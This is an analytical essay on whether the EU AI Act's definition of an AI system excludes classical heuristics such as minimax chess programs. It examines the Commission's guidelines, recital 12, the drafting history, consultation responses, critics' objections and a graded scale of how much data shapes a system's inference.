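# The exclusion of classical heuristics from the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system

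## What the guidelines exclude, and how a minimax chess program works

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. Most of its rules apply only to "AI systems" and don't cover other software, whatever people use it for. In 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, issued guidelines on what the term covers. They exclude "systems based on classical heuristics", along with basic data processing, simple prediction systems and tools for improving mathematical optimisation. Classical heuristics are, roughly, methods that look for a good-enough answer by following human-written rules, without learning from data. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses minimax, a search procedure that picks the move whose worst outcome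 is least bad.

The Act's bans and its duties for high-risk systems apply only to software that meets the definition of an AI system. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page. High-risk AI systems, such as those used in credit scoring or recruitment, carry the heaviest duties short of a ban, and a few other kinds carry transparency duties. (General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have their own chapter and definition.) A company that wrongly decides its software is not an AI system can be fined up to 7% of annual worldwide turnover for prohibited practices and up to 3% for breaches of the high-risk duties, according to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025). Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on AI systems that generate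 non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, starts on 2 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The definition and recital 12

Article 3(1) of the Act, which stands in full on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines an AI system in one long sentence. The European Commission, in *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), splits that sentence into seven elements:

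1. An AI system is "a machine-based system", which takes in any software running on hardware.
2. It is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", so it has some independence from human involvement.
3. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it may change its own behaviour while in use. Because of the word "may", a system can lack this and still qualify.
4. It works towards "explicit or implicit objectives".
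5. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
6. Those outputs are things "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions".
7. They "can influence physical or virtual environments".

Six of the seven elements do not exclude an old-fashioned chess program. It runs on a machine and chooses its moves without a person steering each one. Adaptiveness is optional. The programmer has given it an objective, and its moves are decisions that change the state of a board. Only the fifth element, inference, remains. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) follows the legal scholar Philipp Hacker in arguing that conventional software in general may also meet the other elements, so inference has to distinguish AI from other software.

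The Act explains inference in recital 12, a passage of the preamble, rather than in its articles. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. According to the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, a "key characteristic of AI systems is their capability to infer", and the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". "Natural persons" is the legal term for human beings, as opposed to companies.

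The recital uses "inference" to mean both the process of obtaining outputs and a capability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". A program obtains outputs whenever it runs, but plenty of software never derives models or algorithms. That derivation happens mainly in what the guidelines call the building phase, the period before use in which developers make the system's model or rules.

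Recital 12 also names two families of techniques that enable inference while a system is being built. One is machine learning, and the other is logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which draw conclusions from knowledge or rules that people have encoded. Under the recital, inference must also go beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling".

### The status of the guidelines

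The European Commission approved the content of the draft guidelines on 6 February 2025, as C(2025) 924, four days after the definition began to apply. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) noted in late April that the Commission had still not formally adopted the text. The Commission adopted it on 29 July 2025, as C(2025) 5053. Paragraph 48, which covers classical heuristics, is identical in both versions.

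Neither version of the guidelines is legally binding. The Act required the Commission to write guidelines on the definition, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in paragraph 7. A court could therefore hold that a minimax program is an AI system. A company that had relied on paragraph 48 could cite it in its defence, but that argument might fail. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that an exhaustive list of systems inside or outside it is impossible.

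When the European Commission published the draft, it promised in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025) to update the guidelines "as necessary", in light of practical experience and new use cases. No revision had appeared by October 2026, when its overview page still directed readers to the original publication. The European Parliament and Council have not changed the definition of an AI system either. Their only changes to Article 3 were to redefine "safety component" and add two definitions of company size.

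### Paragraph 48, sentence by sentence

None of the six sentences in paragraph 48 states that heuristic systems fall outside the definition. The exclusion comes from the paragraph's position under the heading "Systems outside the scope of the AI system definition", after an introduction in which the European Commission writes that some systems with a narrow capacity to infer "may nevertheless fall outside" the definition. In the paragraphs on optimisation and simple prediction, the Commission writes explicitly that the systems "fall outside" it.

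The Commission defines classical heuristics as relying on "experience-based methods to find approximate solutions efficiently", and adds that programmers commonly use them where an exact solution would take too much time or too many resources. Chess is such a problem. White has 20 legal first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, which makes 400 possible sequences after one move apiece and 197,281 after two. No computer can follow every sequence to the end of the game, so a chess program has to stop somewhere and estimate how good the position is. The estimate draws on the experience of generations of players, who concluded, for example, that a rook is worth more than a bishop. A programmer can write that judgment into the program as a number.

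The third sentence is the least precise. The Commission lists rules, pattern recognition and trial and error as typical features of heuristics, and contrasts them with "data-driven learning". But much of machine learning is pattern recognition, and elsewhere in the guidelines the Commission describes reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, as learning "by trial and error". Only the contrast with learning from data distinguishes heuristics from machine learning.

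The contrast is sharper in the fourth sentence, where machine learning systems "adjust their models based on input-output relationships", while heuristic systems "apply predefined rules or algorithms to derive solutions". In the Commission's own example of machine learning, developers train a spam filter on emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and the filter learns which patterns distinguish the two. A heuristic filter would apply a rule that somebody wrote, such as sending any message with "lottery" in the subject line and an unknown sender to the junk folder.

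The guidelines then give the example of a chess program that uses minimax with "heuristic evaluation functions" and can assess positions "without requiring prior learning from data". An evaluation function is a formula that scores a position without playing the game to its end. The example fits only programs whose formula was written by a person, and many modern chess engines have learned theirs from data.

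The paragraph ends with the remark that heuristic methods may adapt and generalise less well than AI systems that "learn from experience", which here means the machine's own experience. The remark is hard to use as a test because it says only "may" and compares heuristics only with AI systems that learn, leaving out logic- and knowledge-based ones. Adaptiveness after deployment is also optional under Article 3(1), so a lack of it cannot by itself put a system outside the definition. The remark reads more naturally as a description of a common weakness.

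### Minimax by example

Minimax suits games in which two players take turns and one player's gain is the other's loss. The program examines each move it could make, then each reply the opponent could make, and so on down to a set depth. It then scores the positions at that depth.

A simple evaluation function counts material. A pawn is worth 1, a knight 3, a bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The score of a position is the total for the program's pieces minus the total for the opponent's. Each side begins with 39 points, so the starting position scores 0. The king has no value in the count because it is never captured. Programmers usually give checkmate a very large score instead.

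Suppose both sides have equal material and the program can play one of two moves, A or B. The opponent has two replies to each, and the program searches no further than those replies.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Change in material | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | the program wins a knight | +3 |
| A | second | the program loses a rook for a bishop | -2 |
| B | first | the program wins a pawn | +1 |
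| B | second | the players trade knights | 0 |

The opponent wants the score as low as possible. After A, then, the program must expect the second reply, and A is worth -2. After B it must again expect the second reply, and B is worth 0. The program takes the higher of the two values and plays B. In symbols:

- value of A = min(+3, -2) = -2
- value of B = min(+1, 0) = 0
- value of the best move = max(-2, 0) = 0, so the program plays B

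A program that scored each move by its best possible outcome would have chosen A for the chance to win the knight. One that averaged over the replies would have rated both moves equally, at +0.5. Minimax chooses B because it scores each move on the assumption that the opponent will make the strongest reply.

A deeper search alternates the same two steps over more positions. If the search stops at a position p, its value V(p) is the score from the evaluation function. Otherwise, if the program is to move, V(p) is the highest value among the positions it can reach in one move. If the opponent is to move, V(p) is the lowest value among the positions the opponent can reach in one move.

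A chess program's scores are approximate because it usually stops searching before the end of the game. A position that scores +3 may be hopeless if the opponent has a checkmate one move beyond the point where the program stopped. In noughts and crosses, a computer can search every line to the end and count only wins, draws and losses, so minimax gives exact answers and needs no heuristic.

In the example, a person chose the five piece values and wrote the procedure: list the moves, list the replies, take the lowest score for each move, and play the move whose lowest score is highest. The program calculated move B from the position, and nobody had written "play B" into it. The programmer may never have seen this position, and could easily lose to the program.

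Playing a game does not change the program's piece values, so the same position will produce B again tomorrow. If the programmer lowered the value of a rook to 3, the second line under A would score 0 and the two moves would tie, but the program cannot make that change itself. In the terms of recital 12, the program obtains outputs but does not derive a model or algorithm from data.

Poretschkin grades systems on five levels by how much data shapes the mapping from inputs to outputs. At Level 0, people fix the whole mapping in advance, and a minimax program with hand-written scores appears to belong there. But the scale covers only learning systems, not logic- and knowledge-based approaches, so placing minimax at Level 0 does not show whether it is one of those approaches.

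### Beyond chess

Chess programs themselves are not a regulatory concern. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence* page gives video games as an example of minimal risk, and the European Commission notes in the guidelines that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act. If the Commission had included minimax in the definition, the makers of chess programs would have had few obligations beyond a general duty to support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty the European Parliament and Council softened in 2026.

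The example matters because many scheduling, routing and allocation programs also combine a hand-written score with a hand-written search. A delivery-planning program might build a route by always choosing the nearest unvisited stop, then swap pairs of stops until no swap shortens the route. A hospital's rota software might add penalty points for every refused leave request and every night shift followed by an early start, then trade shifts between nurses until the total stops falling. A program for allocating school places might search for the assignment that scores highest under a points scheme that officials drew up.

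None of these involves an opponent, so none uses minimax, but they all fit the description in paragraph 48 because they follow predefined rules, give an approximate answer and don't learn from data. A van's route is unlikely to concern regulators, but the management of workers and access to education are both on the European Commission's list of high-risk areas. For software in those areas, the interpretation of paragraph 48 can determine whether a developer has to meet all of the high-risk duties or none.

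## The case for excluding rule-based search

Paragraph 48 of the guidelines describes classical heuristics but gives almost no argument for excluding them, so a defender of the exclusion has to build one from other paragraphs of the guidelines and from recital 12. Most of that argument depends on what Article 3(1) means by a system that "infers" how to generate outputs, and on whether the inference must happen during development or while the system runs.

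### Inference and the building phase

The European Commission divides a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, which begins with deployment. A system need not show all seven elements of the definition in both phases (paragraph 10). The Commission says that outputs are obtained mainly in the use phase, while models or algorithms are derived mainly in the building phase (paragraph 28). It then argues that inferring "how to generate outputs" means more than working out an output from an input, and that the phrase "should be understood as referring to the building phase" (paragraph 29).

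The argument depends on the word "how". A minimax program works out a move from a position, but it doesn't work out how to choose moves, because the programmer settled that beforehand. Two chess programs could use the same search and the same five piece values, with the values typed in by a programmer in the first and learned in the second by an algorithm that compared the material on the board with the results of a million past games. The programs would play identical moves. On the building-phase reading, only the second has a claim to be an AI system, because only its developers used a technique that derived something from data.

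The building-phase reading treats two identical players differently, which may seem odd, but the obvious alternatives are worse. If inference meant only getting outputs from inputs, a pocket calculator would infer. If it meant learning during use, many trained systems would fall outside the Act, since developers often freeze a model before release. The Commission knew of this problem. The questionnaire in the European AI Office's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines* (2024) mentions that systems built with AI techniques that "remain static after deployment" had raised questions about the Act's scope. The building-phase reading classifies a system by how its developers made it, so it includes a frozen spam filter but excludes a chess program with hand-written scores.

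*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists and lawyers at two German universities, reached much the same result before the guidelines appeared. It gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. A compiler can be extremely complex, but on the paper's reading it is not AI because it does not infer how to decide its outputs. The other example is software that decides asylum claims, which is an AI system if it learned its method from data but not if it applies rules that people defined. The paper accepts that the Act therefore misses some complex, high-risk software.

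Hermanns and colleagues also explain why some narrow reading is necessary. Under recital 12, logic- and knowledge-based approaches infer from "encoded knowledge or symbolic representation of the task to be solved". Arguably every program does that, so a literal reading would make all software AI. They limit the phrase by relying on the word "how" in the Act's definition. On their reading, a logic-based asylum system would still count as AI if it first inferred a method for deciding cases and then applied it. But they doubt that such systems can exist, as did the logicians they informally asked. This is a weakness of their reading, because if they are right, one of the two families of AI techniques in recital 12 has hardly any members. They leave open a possible exception for expert systems, which are programs that draw conclusions from a large store of specialists' knowledge.

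Writing after the guidelines were published, Poretschkin and Tabea Naeven reach a similar test by different reasoning. In their view, a system can infer only if data have at least partly shaped the form of its mapping from inputs to outputs.

The Commission ties the derivation of models "primarily" to the building phase but says it is not limited to that phase. Someone could therefore object to this reading by arguing that the tree of possible moves and replies a minimax program builds during play is a model of the next few moves. The natural answer is that the tree is intermediate work, like the carried digits in a long addition. The program can discard it after each move, and the rules for building and scoring the next tree stay the same.

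### Human-written rules and narrow inference

Recital 12 offers a more direct argument because it excludes from the definition systems that only execute human-made rules. A minimax program may examine millions of positions, but each calculation follows an instruction that a person wrote.

The word "solely" makes this test strict. If a learning algorithm had produced even one of the five piece values, the rules would no longer come solely from people. A developer who tunes a hand-written scoring formula on past data therefore can't safely rely on the exclusion.

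Minimax fits the recital's full phrase, "simpler traditional software systems or programming approaches", because it is an old approach and simple enough to fit on a page. An opponent could object that a strong chess program is not a simple system, but the phrase also covers approaches, and the difficulty of chess comes from the number of positions in the game, not from the procedure.

If a court held that choosing a move is inference, the Commission could still rely on paragraph 41, where it accepts that some systems can infer "in a narrow manner" and yet fall outside the definition because of their "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". A program that counts pieces fits that description fairly well, because it doesn't look for patterns in past games and never changes its scoring.

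These are alternative arguments. On the building-phase reading, the chess program does not infer in the relevant sense at all, whereas in paragraph 41 the Commission accepts that it infers to some extent but treats this as too slight to matter. The Commission's argument is weaker, because Article 3(1) sets no minimum amount of inference. The closest the Act comes to one is recital 12, which requires inference to go beyond basic data processing.

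### The three neighbouring exclusions

Paragraph 41 introduces all four exclusions, but the Commission then gives a different reason for each of the other three.

| Excluded systems | Example | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for improving mathematical optimisation (paragraphs 42-45) | A weather model that uses machine learning to approximate cloud processes and so runs faster | They can infer but don't go beyond basic data processing. They serve to improve computational performance, and many years of established use can be a sign that a system belongs here. |
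| Basic data processing (paragraphs 46-47) | A database search for every customer who bought a certain product last month | They follow fixed human-written instructions, without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. |
| Simple prediction systems (paragraphs 49-51) | A forecast that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average | A basic statistical learning rule can achieve their performance. |

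The Commission excludes the weather model, even though it has learned from data, because its purpose is to speed up an established calculation. For the same reason, the Commission excludes a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic so that the operator can allocate power and bandwidth. Such systems may adjust themselves, but the adjustments improve their computing performance without changing their decision-making "in an intelligent way".

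The Commission concedes that simple prediction systems may also use machine learning in a technical sense, but it excludes them because they achieve so little. For example, a tool that always predicts the historical average share price is useful mainly as a baseline for judging whether a more advanced model is worth having.

The Commission's reason for excluding basic data processing is the closest to its reason for excluding heuristics, but it is wider, because the Commission requires that the system not reason or model as well as not learn. Its examples include a sales dashboard that charts revenue by region without recommending how to raise it.

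These arguments offer little support for paragraph 48. A chess program isn't meant to speed up another calculation, and it can't choose good moves by averaging past results. The dispute is over whether searching through moves and replies counts as "reasoning", so the paragraphs on basic data processing can't settle it. Long use seems a more promising argument, because programmers have used minimax for chess since the 1950s, but age alone isn't enough to justify the exclusion. Expert systems for medical diagnosis date from the 1970s, and the Commission cites early ones as examples of AI.

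Classical heuristics are therefore the only group that the Commission excludes mainly because they don't learn from data. This matters for software like the hospital rota program, whose developer can't easily rely on the optimisation paragraphs. Those paragraphs, which Poretschkin and Naeven also find confusing, cover tools that make optimisation methods faster, but a rota program's output is itself a decision about who works nights. The developer has to rely on paragraph 48 and the arguments behind it instead.

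### The drafting history

The Act's early drafts counted software built with search methods as AI. The Commission's April 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software developed with any of the techniques listed in Annex I, which were machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". Minimax is a search method, so the chess program in the Commission's example would have been an AI system under that proposal.

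Critics objected at once that the list took in ordinary software. Glauner (2021), in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, argued that it turned almost all existing and future software into "AI". His example was a program that computes the mean of some numbers, which met the definition because it uses a statistical procedure. Glauner, who teaches AI at a German technical university, had made his case to German and French parliamentarians that May. He opposed AI-specific regulation in general, but his example is correct on the wording of the annex. Malgieri and Tiani (2021), in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, also recorded the accusation that the definition was too broad.

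The Council, where member state governments negotiate EU laws, narrowed the definition in two stages. The first was its compromise text of November 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*. This text kept the list of techniques but required an AI system to infer how to achieve its objectives "through learning, reasoning or modelling". The Slovenian presidency, which drafted it, wanted to exclude "more traditional software systems that are normally not considered as artificial intelligence".

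A year later the governments deleted Annex I. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) limited the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and described each in a new recital. It also contained an early version of the sentence that the exclusion now relies on. Under that version, a system that uses rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations" would not be an AI system.

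But the Council kept "search and optimisation methods" in that text by moving them into both new recitals, as an example of machine learning and again as an example of logic- and knowledge-based approaches. For a time, the sentence about human-made rules stood a few lines above two statements that search methods can be AI. The governments that approved the text can hardly have thought that the sentence excluded search as such.

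The final draft, which the law firm Schönherr circulated as *AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (2024), no longer contains the two recitals. Its single recital on the definition is close to the present recital 12. It keeps the sentence about human-made rules and both families of techniques, but does not list particular methods.

This history is good evidence that the legislators wanted a narrower law than the Commission had proposed and worried about covering ordinary software, but it is much weaker evidence that they meant to exclude search. The same deletions removed supervised learning, deep learning and expert systems, and nobody infers that those are no longer AI. The negotiators had another motive for dropping the list, since the final draft calls for a definition "closely aligned with the work of international organisations", and the adopted wording follows the OECD's.

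The legislators also kept logic- and knowledge-based approaches, one of the two families in which the Council had placed search methods in 2022. When the European Commission described that family in paragraph 39 of the guidelines, it repeated the Council's list of examples almost word for word, including search and optimisation methods. A defender of the exclusion can use the drafts to show a general aim, but not to show that anyone decided whether a chess program should be excluded.

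### The 2024 consultation

The Commission consulted the public on the definition from 13 November to 11 December 2024. In its questionnaire, the European AI Office called inference a key distinguishing characteristic of AI systems and described autonomy, objectives and adaptiveness as helpful but "not decisive". Respondents rated, from 1 to 10, how much each of the seven elements needed clarification.

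Inference received a rating of 10 from 142 respondents and a 1 from only 32, according to CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), which the Brussels think tank wrote under contract to the Commission. Adaptiveness received a 10 from 111 respondents. By contrast, "a machine-based system" received a 10 from 37 respondents and a 1 from 125.

Many respondents wanted the guidelines to exclude rule-based systems that can't learn or adapt. They mentioned tax calculation software, simple automation scripts and database management systems, and many also wanted linear and logistic regression excluded. Others feared that developers would "reframe AI systems as traditional software to evade scrutiny", and asked for guidelines that would prevent this. CEPS recommended a list of non-AI examples, which the Commission later provided, but suggested looking at a system's effects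 on society as well as its technical features.

Industry organisations, AI providers and deployers (those who use AI systems in their work) made up 47.2% of the respondents, and citizens 5.74%. CEPS called the sample significantly skewed. The replies are decent evidence that businesses found the definition unclear, but much weaker evidence of whether the public wanted rule-based software left out.

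FEDMA's *Response to the consultation*, from the European data and marketing federation, contrasted AI with traditional systems that rely on "static, deterministic, hard-coded rules". FEDMA wanted the Commission to clarify that inference involves learning from data or adjusting to new information after deployment. The Commission could not adopt that as a general test, because recital 12 also counts logic- and knowledge-based approaches as AI, but it applied nearly the same test to classical heuristics.

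In its reply to the European AI Office, the Actuarial Association of Europe asked it to exclude insurers' usual pricing and reserving tools, which the association called "deterministic and static". These include generalised linear models, formulas that might estimate a driver's likely claims from age and type of car. The association pointed out that their parameters stay fixed after the initial calibration. But calibration fits those parameters to data during the building phase. On the Commission's reading of inference, an insurer's pricing formula therefore looks more like AI than a chess program with hand-written piece values, although neither changes in use.

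## The objection that the guidelines contradict themselves

The Commission counts an early expert system for medical diagnosis as AI but excludes a minimax chess program, although both follow rules that people wrote and neither learns from data. The guidelines are therefore consistent only if the two systems differ in some other relevant way.

### The conflicting paragraphs

The main conflict is between paragraphs 39 and 48. In paragraph 39 the European Commission describes the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that count as AI, including expert systems and "search and optimisation methods". Such systems start from "rules, facts and relationships encoded by human experts", reason with operations such as "sorting, searching, matching, chaining", and can apply "predefined rules" to new situations. In paragraph 48 the Commission also uses the phrase "predefined rules" to explain how heuristic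 systems differ from machine learning.

The chess program fully fits the description in paragraph 39. Its piece values are knowledge that people encoded, and it applies them to new positions by searching. Paragraph 48 doesn't resolve this objection, because the only contrast it draws is with machine learning.

The Commission also writes in paragraph 59 that AI systems can produce more nuanced outputs "by using expert-defined rules to make decisions", with more sophisticated reasoning "in structured environments". A chessboard is a highly structured environment. Paragraph 15 explains a system's inference capacity as the ability to generate outputs such as decisions, which a chess program has. This explanation is hard to reconcile with paragraph 29, where inferring "how to" generate outputs means more than producing them.

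The guidelines are also hard to follow on medical expert systems. In paragraph 39 the Commission gives early ones as a prominent example of AI, but in paragraph 55 it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The word "certain" avoids an outright contradiction, since some expert systems could be AI and others not. But the only difference the Commission gives is that the non-AI ones can't handle as much complexity as a self-driving car does. By that test, the early expert systems should be the first to be excluded.

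The conflict over adaptiveness is weaker. In paragraph 23 the Commission makes adaptiveness optional, yet in paragraph 48 it says heuristics "may lack adaptability". *How to Define an AI System under the AI Act* (Bellon, Capel and colleagues, 2025), a short guide for data protection officers, calls adaptiveness "not a decisive criterion, but more an indicator". If this is right, the Commission can cite a lack of adaptiveness as one sign among others that a system falls outside the definition, without making adaptiveness a requirement.

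Paragraph 41 has the same problem. It describes the excluded systems as having a limited capacity to "adjust autonomously their output". If adjusting means learning during use, a spam filter that stops learning after training can't do it either, yet it counts as AI. If adjusting only means giving different outputs for different inputs, the excluded chess program can do it too.

### What the OECD counts as AI

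The Act's definition follows that of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The guidelines cite the OECD's explanatory memorandum on that definition (OECD, 2024). *What is AI?*, an OECD post that explains and quotes the memorandum, suggests that hand-coded rules can be enough for a system to count as AI under it. The models inside an AI system may be "developed manually or automatically". One example is a driving system with the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop". Its objectives are implicit in its rules, and people typically write such rules. Game-playing systems are among the examples of AI systems with explicit objectives.

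The post also discusses Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example of symbolic AI, which works from explicit representations of knowledge. Engineers gave Deep Blue the rules of chess, which let it play legal moves but not good ones. The good moves came largely from its "prodigious ability to reason about future trajectories in the game". If looking ahead is reasoning, a minimax program does one of the three things recital 12 calls for (learning, reasoning or modelling).

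According to the OECD post, readers should understand "infer how to generate outputs" as "also referring to the build phase", but paragraph 29 of the guidelines drops the word "also". With that word, a system could also infer while it runs, which would greatly weaken the argument that a chess program settles nothing about its method during play.

None of this binds a European court. The post presents personal views and accepts that a law may need extra criteria to narrow the definition. The EU's legislators did add one, the sentence in recital 12 about rules "defined solely by natural persons", which has no counterpart in the OECD's definition. The OECD material is therefore good evidence that specialists regard chess search as AI, but weaker evidence that the Act covers it.

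### Published criticism

Much of the early criticism was about the neighbouring exclusions. The day after the Commission published the draft, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, responded with *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The response criticises two of the Commission's reasons, long use and modest performance, as strange grounds for deciding what counts as AI. Those reasons apply to the paragraphs on optimisation and simple prediction, not to paragraph 48.

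ICCL also argued that the Act still covers logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In its view, paragraph 42 mentions the method only in the context of improving optimisation. A public authority that uses it to decide who is eligible for benefits would be adjusting a decision-making model, which paragraph 45 distinguishes from improving a system's computational performance. This argument is also about optimisation, but it matters for chess programs whose scores come from regression.

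One of ICCL's arguments does apply to heuristics. ICCL argues that paragraph 42 contradicts recital 12 by describing systems that infer but don't go beyond basic data processing, and adds that any one of learning, reasoning or modelling is enough. Paragraph 41, which describes narrow inference, raises the same problem. If reasoning alone is enough, a chess program can't be excluded just because it doesn't learn.

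The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, also published in February 2025, found the exclusion of optimisation odd because many AI tools "are inherently just solving optimisation problems". It objected that the exclusion of physics-based weather models seemed to depend on their purpose rather than their technology. These criticisms, too, concern the paragraphs next to the one on classical heuristics.

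Linklaters' other complaints are more relevant to heuristics, though it did not apply them to paragraph 48. It found little clarity on what "logic-based" means, since "All computer programs use logic". Without a definition, nobody can say whether minimax is logic-based. Linklaters pointed out that some expert systems are "just deterministic, rules-based tools". It also noted that the Commission never says whether adaptiveness, though optional, still indicates an AI system. Bellon and colleagues' reading depends on the assumption that it does.

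The most direct criticism of paragraph 48 came from Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog. It said it was unclear why reliance on rules should exclude heuristics when paragraph 39 seems to bring various rule-based approaches into scope. It traced the problem to recital 12, which excludes systems based on rules defined only by people but includes logic-based and expert systems, whose rules people also define. This seems right, and the Commission could only choose between readings of the recital in its guidelines, not change its text.

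### Attempts to reconcile the paragraphs

The guidelines can be read as excluding only some systems in the four groups. In paragraph 41 the Commission writes that the excluded systems "may include" these groups, and in paragraph 62 it rules out any "automatic determination". On this reading, some search programs are AI systems and others aren't, and each needs its own assessment. That removes the formal contradiction, but it doesn't give developers a test. The only criterion in paragraph 41 is the limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust, and an early expert system with fixed rules seems to have no more of that capacity than a chess program.

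Paragraph 48 does not expressly exclude classical heuristics, but its place under a heading about systems outside the definition leaves little doubt that the Commission considers them excluded. The omission might still help a court that already wanted to treat a heuristic program as AI.

Data Protection Report suggested that the Commission might be separating basic rules from complex ones, whoever wrote them. That would explain why a database filter falls outside the definition and an expert system falls within it. It does not explain the chess example, which the blog took to be based on a "ground-breaking and highly complex" computer. The Commission could reply that minimax itself is simple, but many expert systems also use a simple method, checking whether a rule's conditions hold and then applying the rule.

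A more promising distinction is between encoded knowledge and an encoded procedure. A medical expert system might contain the rules "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis" and "if you suspect meningitis, test the spinal fluid". A general program, called an inference engine, combines the two rules and recommends the test. Specialists can add more rules without changing the engine. A delivery planner that always drives to the nearest unvisited stop has no comparable store of knowledge, only a list of steps. The distinction also fits recital 12, which contrasts "encoded knowledge" with rules that "automatically execute operations".

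This distinction would make the chess program an AI system, although the guidelines exclude it. The minimax procedure contains nothing specific to chess, and with the rules and piece values of draughts it would play draughts. The rules and piece values are the program's encoded knowledge, and the search serves as its inference engine. Conversely, a programmer could write the two medical rules directly into the code as a sequence of steps and get the same recommendation, so whether the law applied would depend on how the programmer had laid out the code. The distinction can justify excluding the delivery planner, but not the chess program, which is the only example in paragraph 48.

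The building-phase reading doesn't justify the example either. Specialists and programmers wrote the rules of the early expert systems before anyone used them, just as they wrote the chess program's scores. If deriving a model or algorithm during development is essential, most of those systems should also be outside the definition.

### Levels of inference

The distinction between learned and hand-written systems is easier to apply, at least at the extremes. Poretschkin and Naeven, who work at Germany's Fraunhofer institute for intelligent analysis, published their five-level scale in June 2026.

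| Level | What the data determine | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because people fix the whole mapping | Hard-coded rules |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula whose form people fixed | Linear and logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several structures, all listed in advance, the system uses | Automatic selection of input variables |
| 3 | The structure itself | Decision trees, comparison with the most similar past cases |
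| 4 | The features in which the system represents its input | Deep neural networks, including large language models |

The paper finds that the guidelines allow two thresholds. If paragraph 42 means that regression models are not AI, Level 1 may fall outside the definition, Level 2 is uncertain, and Levels 3 and 4 fall inside. But fitting a formula to data also derives a model from data in some sense, so Level 1 could already meet the definition. The paper doesn't choose between these readings.

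They tested the scale on credit scoring, with public records of 150,000 borrowers. They built two scorecards, both using logistic regression to set the final points. For the first, an algorithm divided variables such as monthly income into bands and chose which ones to use. For the second, the researchers did both by hand. On a standard measure of how well a model ranks good and bad borrowers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the scorecards scored 0.8517 and 0.8502. Yet the first is at Level 3 and the second at Level 1, because a system takes the level of its highest-level component. Under the stricter threshold, only the first is clearly an AI system.

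The paper does not cover chess, so applying its scale to chess programs extends its work, and the scale can only show how much a program learned. A minimax search whose evaluation function uses piece values typed in by a programmer is at Level 0.

For the second function, keep the same formula but let logistic regression find the values from past games. The program multiplies each difference in material by a weight w, adds the results to get a score s, and converts s into a chance of winning:

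- s = w(pawn) × pawn difference + w(knight) × knight difference + ... and so on for the other pieces
- chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(-s))

The algorithm chooses the weights that make the results of the games most probable. If it arrives at 0.5 for a pawn and 2.5 for a rook, a player who is a pawn ahead has a 62% chance of winning, and one who is a rook ahead has a 92% chance. Dividing both weights by 0.5 gives the familiar values of 1 and 5. Because the chance of winning rises whenever s rises, minimax picks the same moves whether it uses s or the chance of winning. The program is at Level 1 even if all five values match the hand-written ones.

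Game programmers have used this method for decades. *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* (Buro, 1995) introduced logistic regression to game playing with a program for the board game Othello, fitting its weights to positions from about 60,000 games. Buro wrote that early programmers had chosen weights by intuition and adjusted them "until the programmer's patience gave out". In chess, *Texel's Tuning Method* describes how Österlund fitted the scores of his program Texel to 64,000 fast games. His 2014 explanation made the technique popular, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Automated Tuning*. The wiki also records that the makers of Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, had used another method to tune its evaluation by 1990. Many chess programs that look classical have therefore learned something from data.

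The third function is a neural network, which puts the program at Level 4 even though the search is still hand-written. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine that runs on ordinary processors, made this change in stages. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the developers added a network to the code on 6 August 2020. The network and the old hand-made evaluation both fed the same alpha-beta search, a faster form of minimax that skips lines that can't affect the result. In a 60,000-game test between the two, the network won 24,193 games and lost 8,543. Stockfish 12 used the network by default from September 2020. The developers deleted the hand-made evaluation in July 2023, and Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024, was the first release without it. They trained the network for Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions.

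| Evaluation function | Level | If regression is not AI | If fitting numbers is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values typed by hand | 0 | No learning that counts | No learning that counts |
| The same values fitted by logistic regression | 1 | Probably outside | AI system |
| Neural network | 4 | AI system | AI system |

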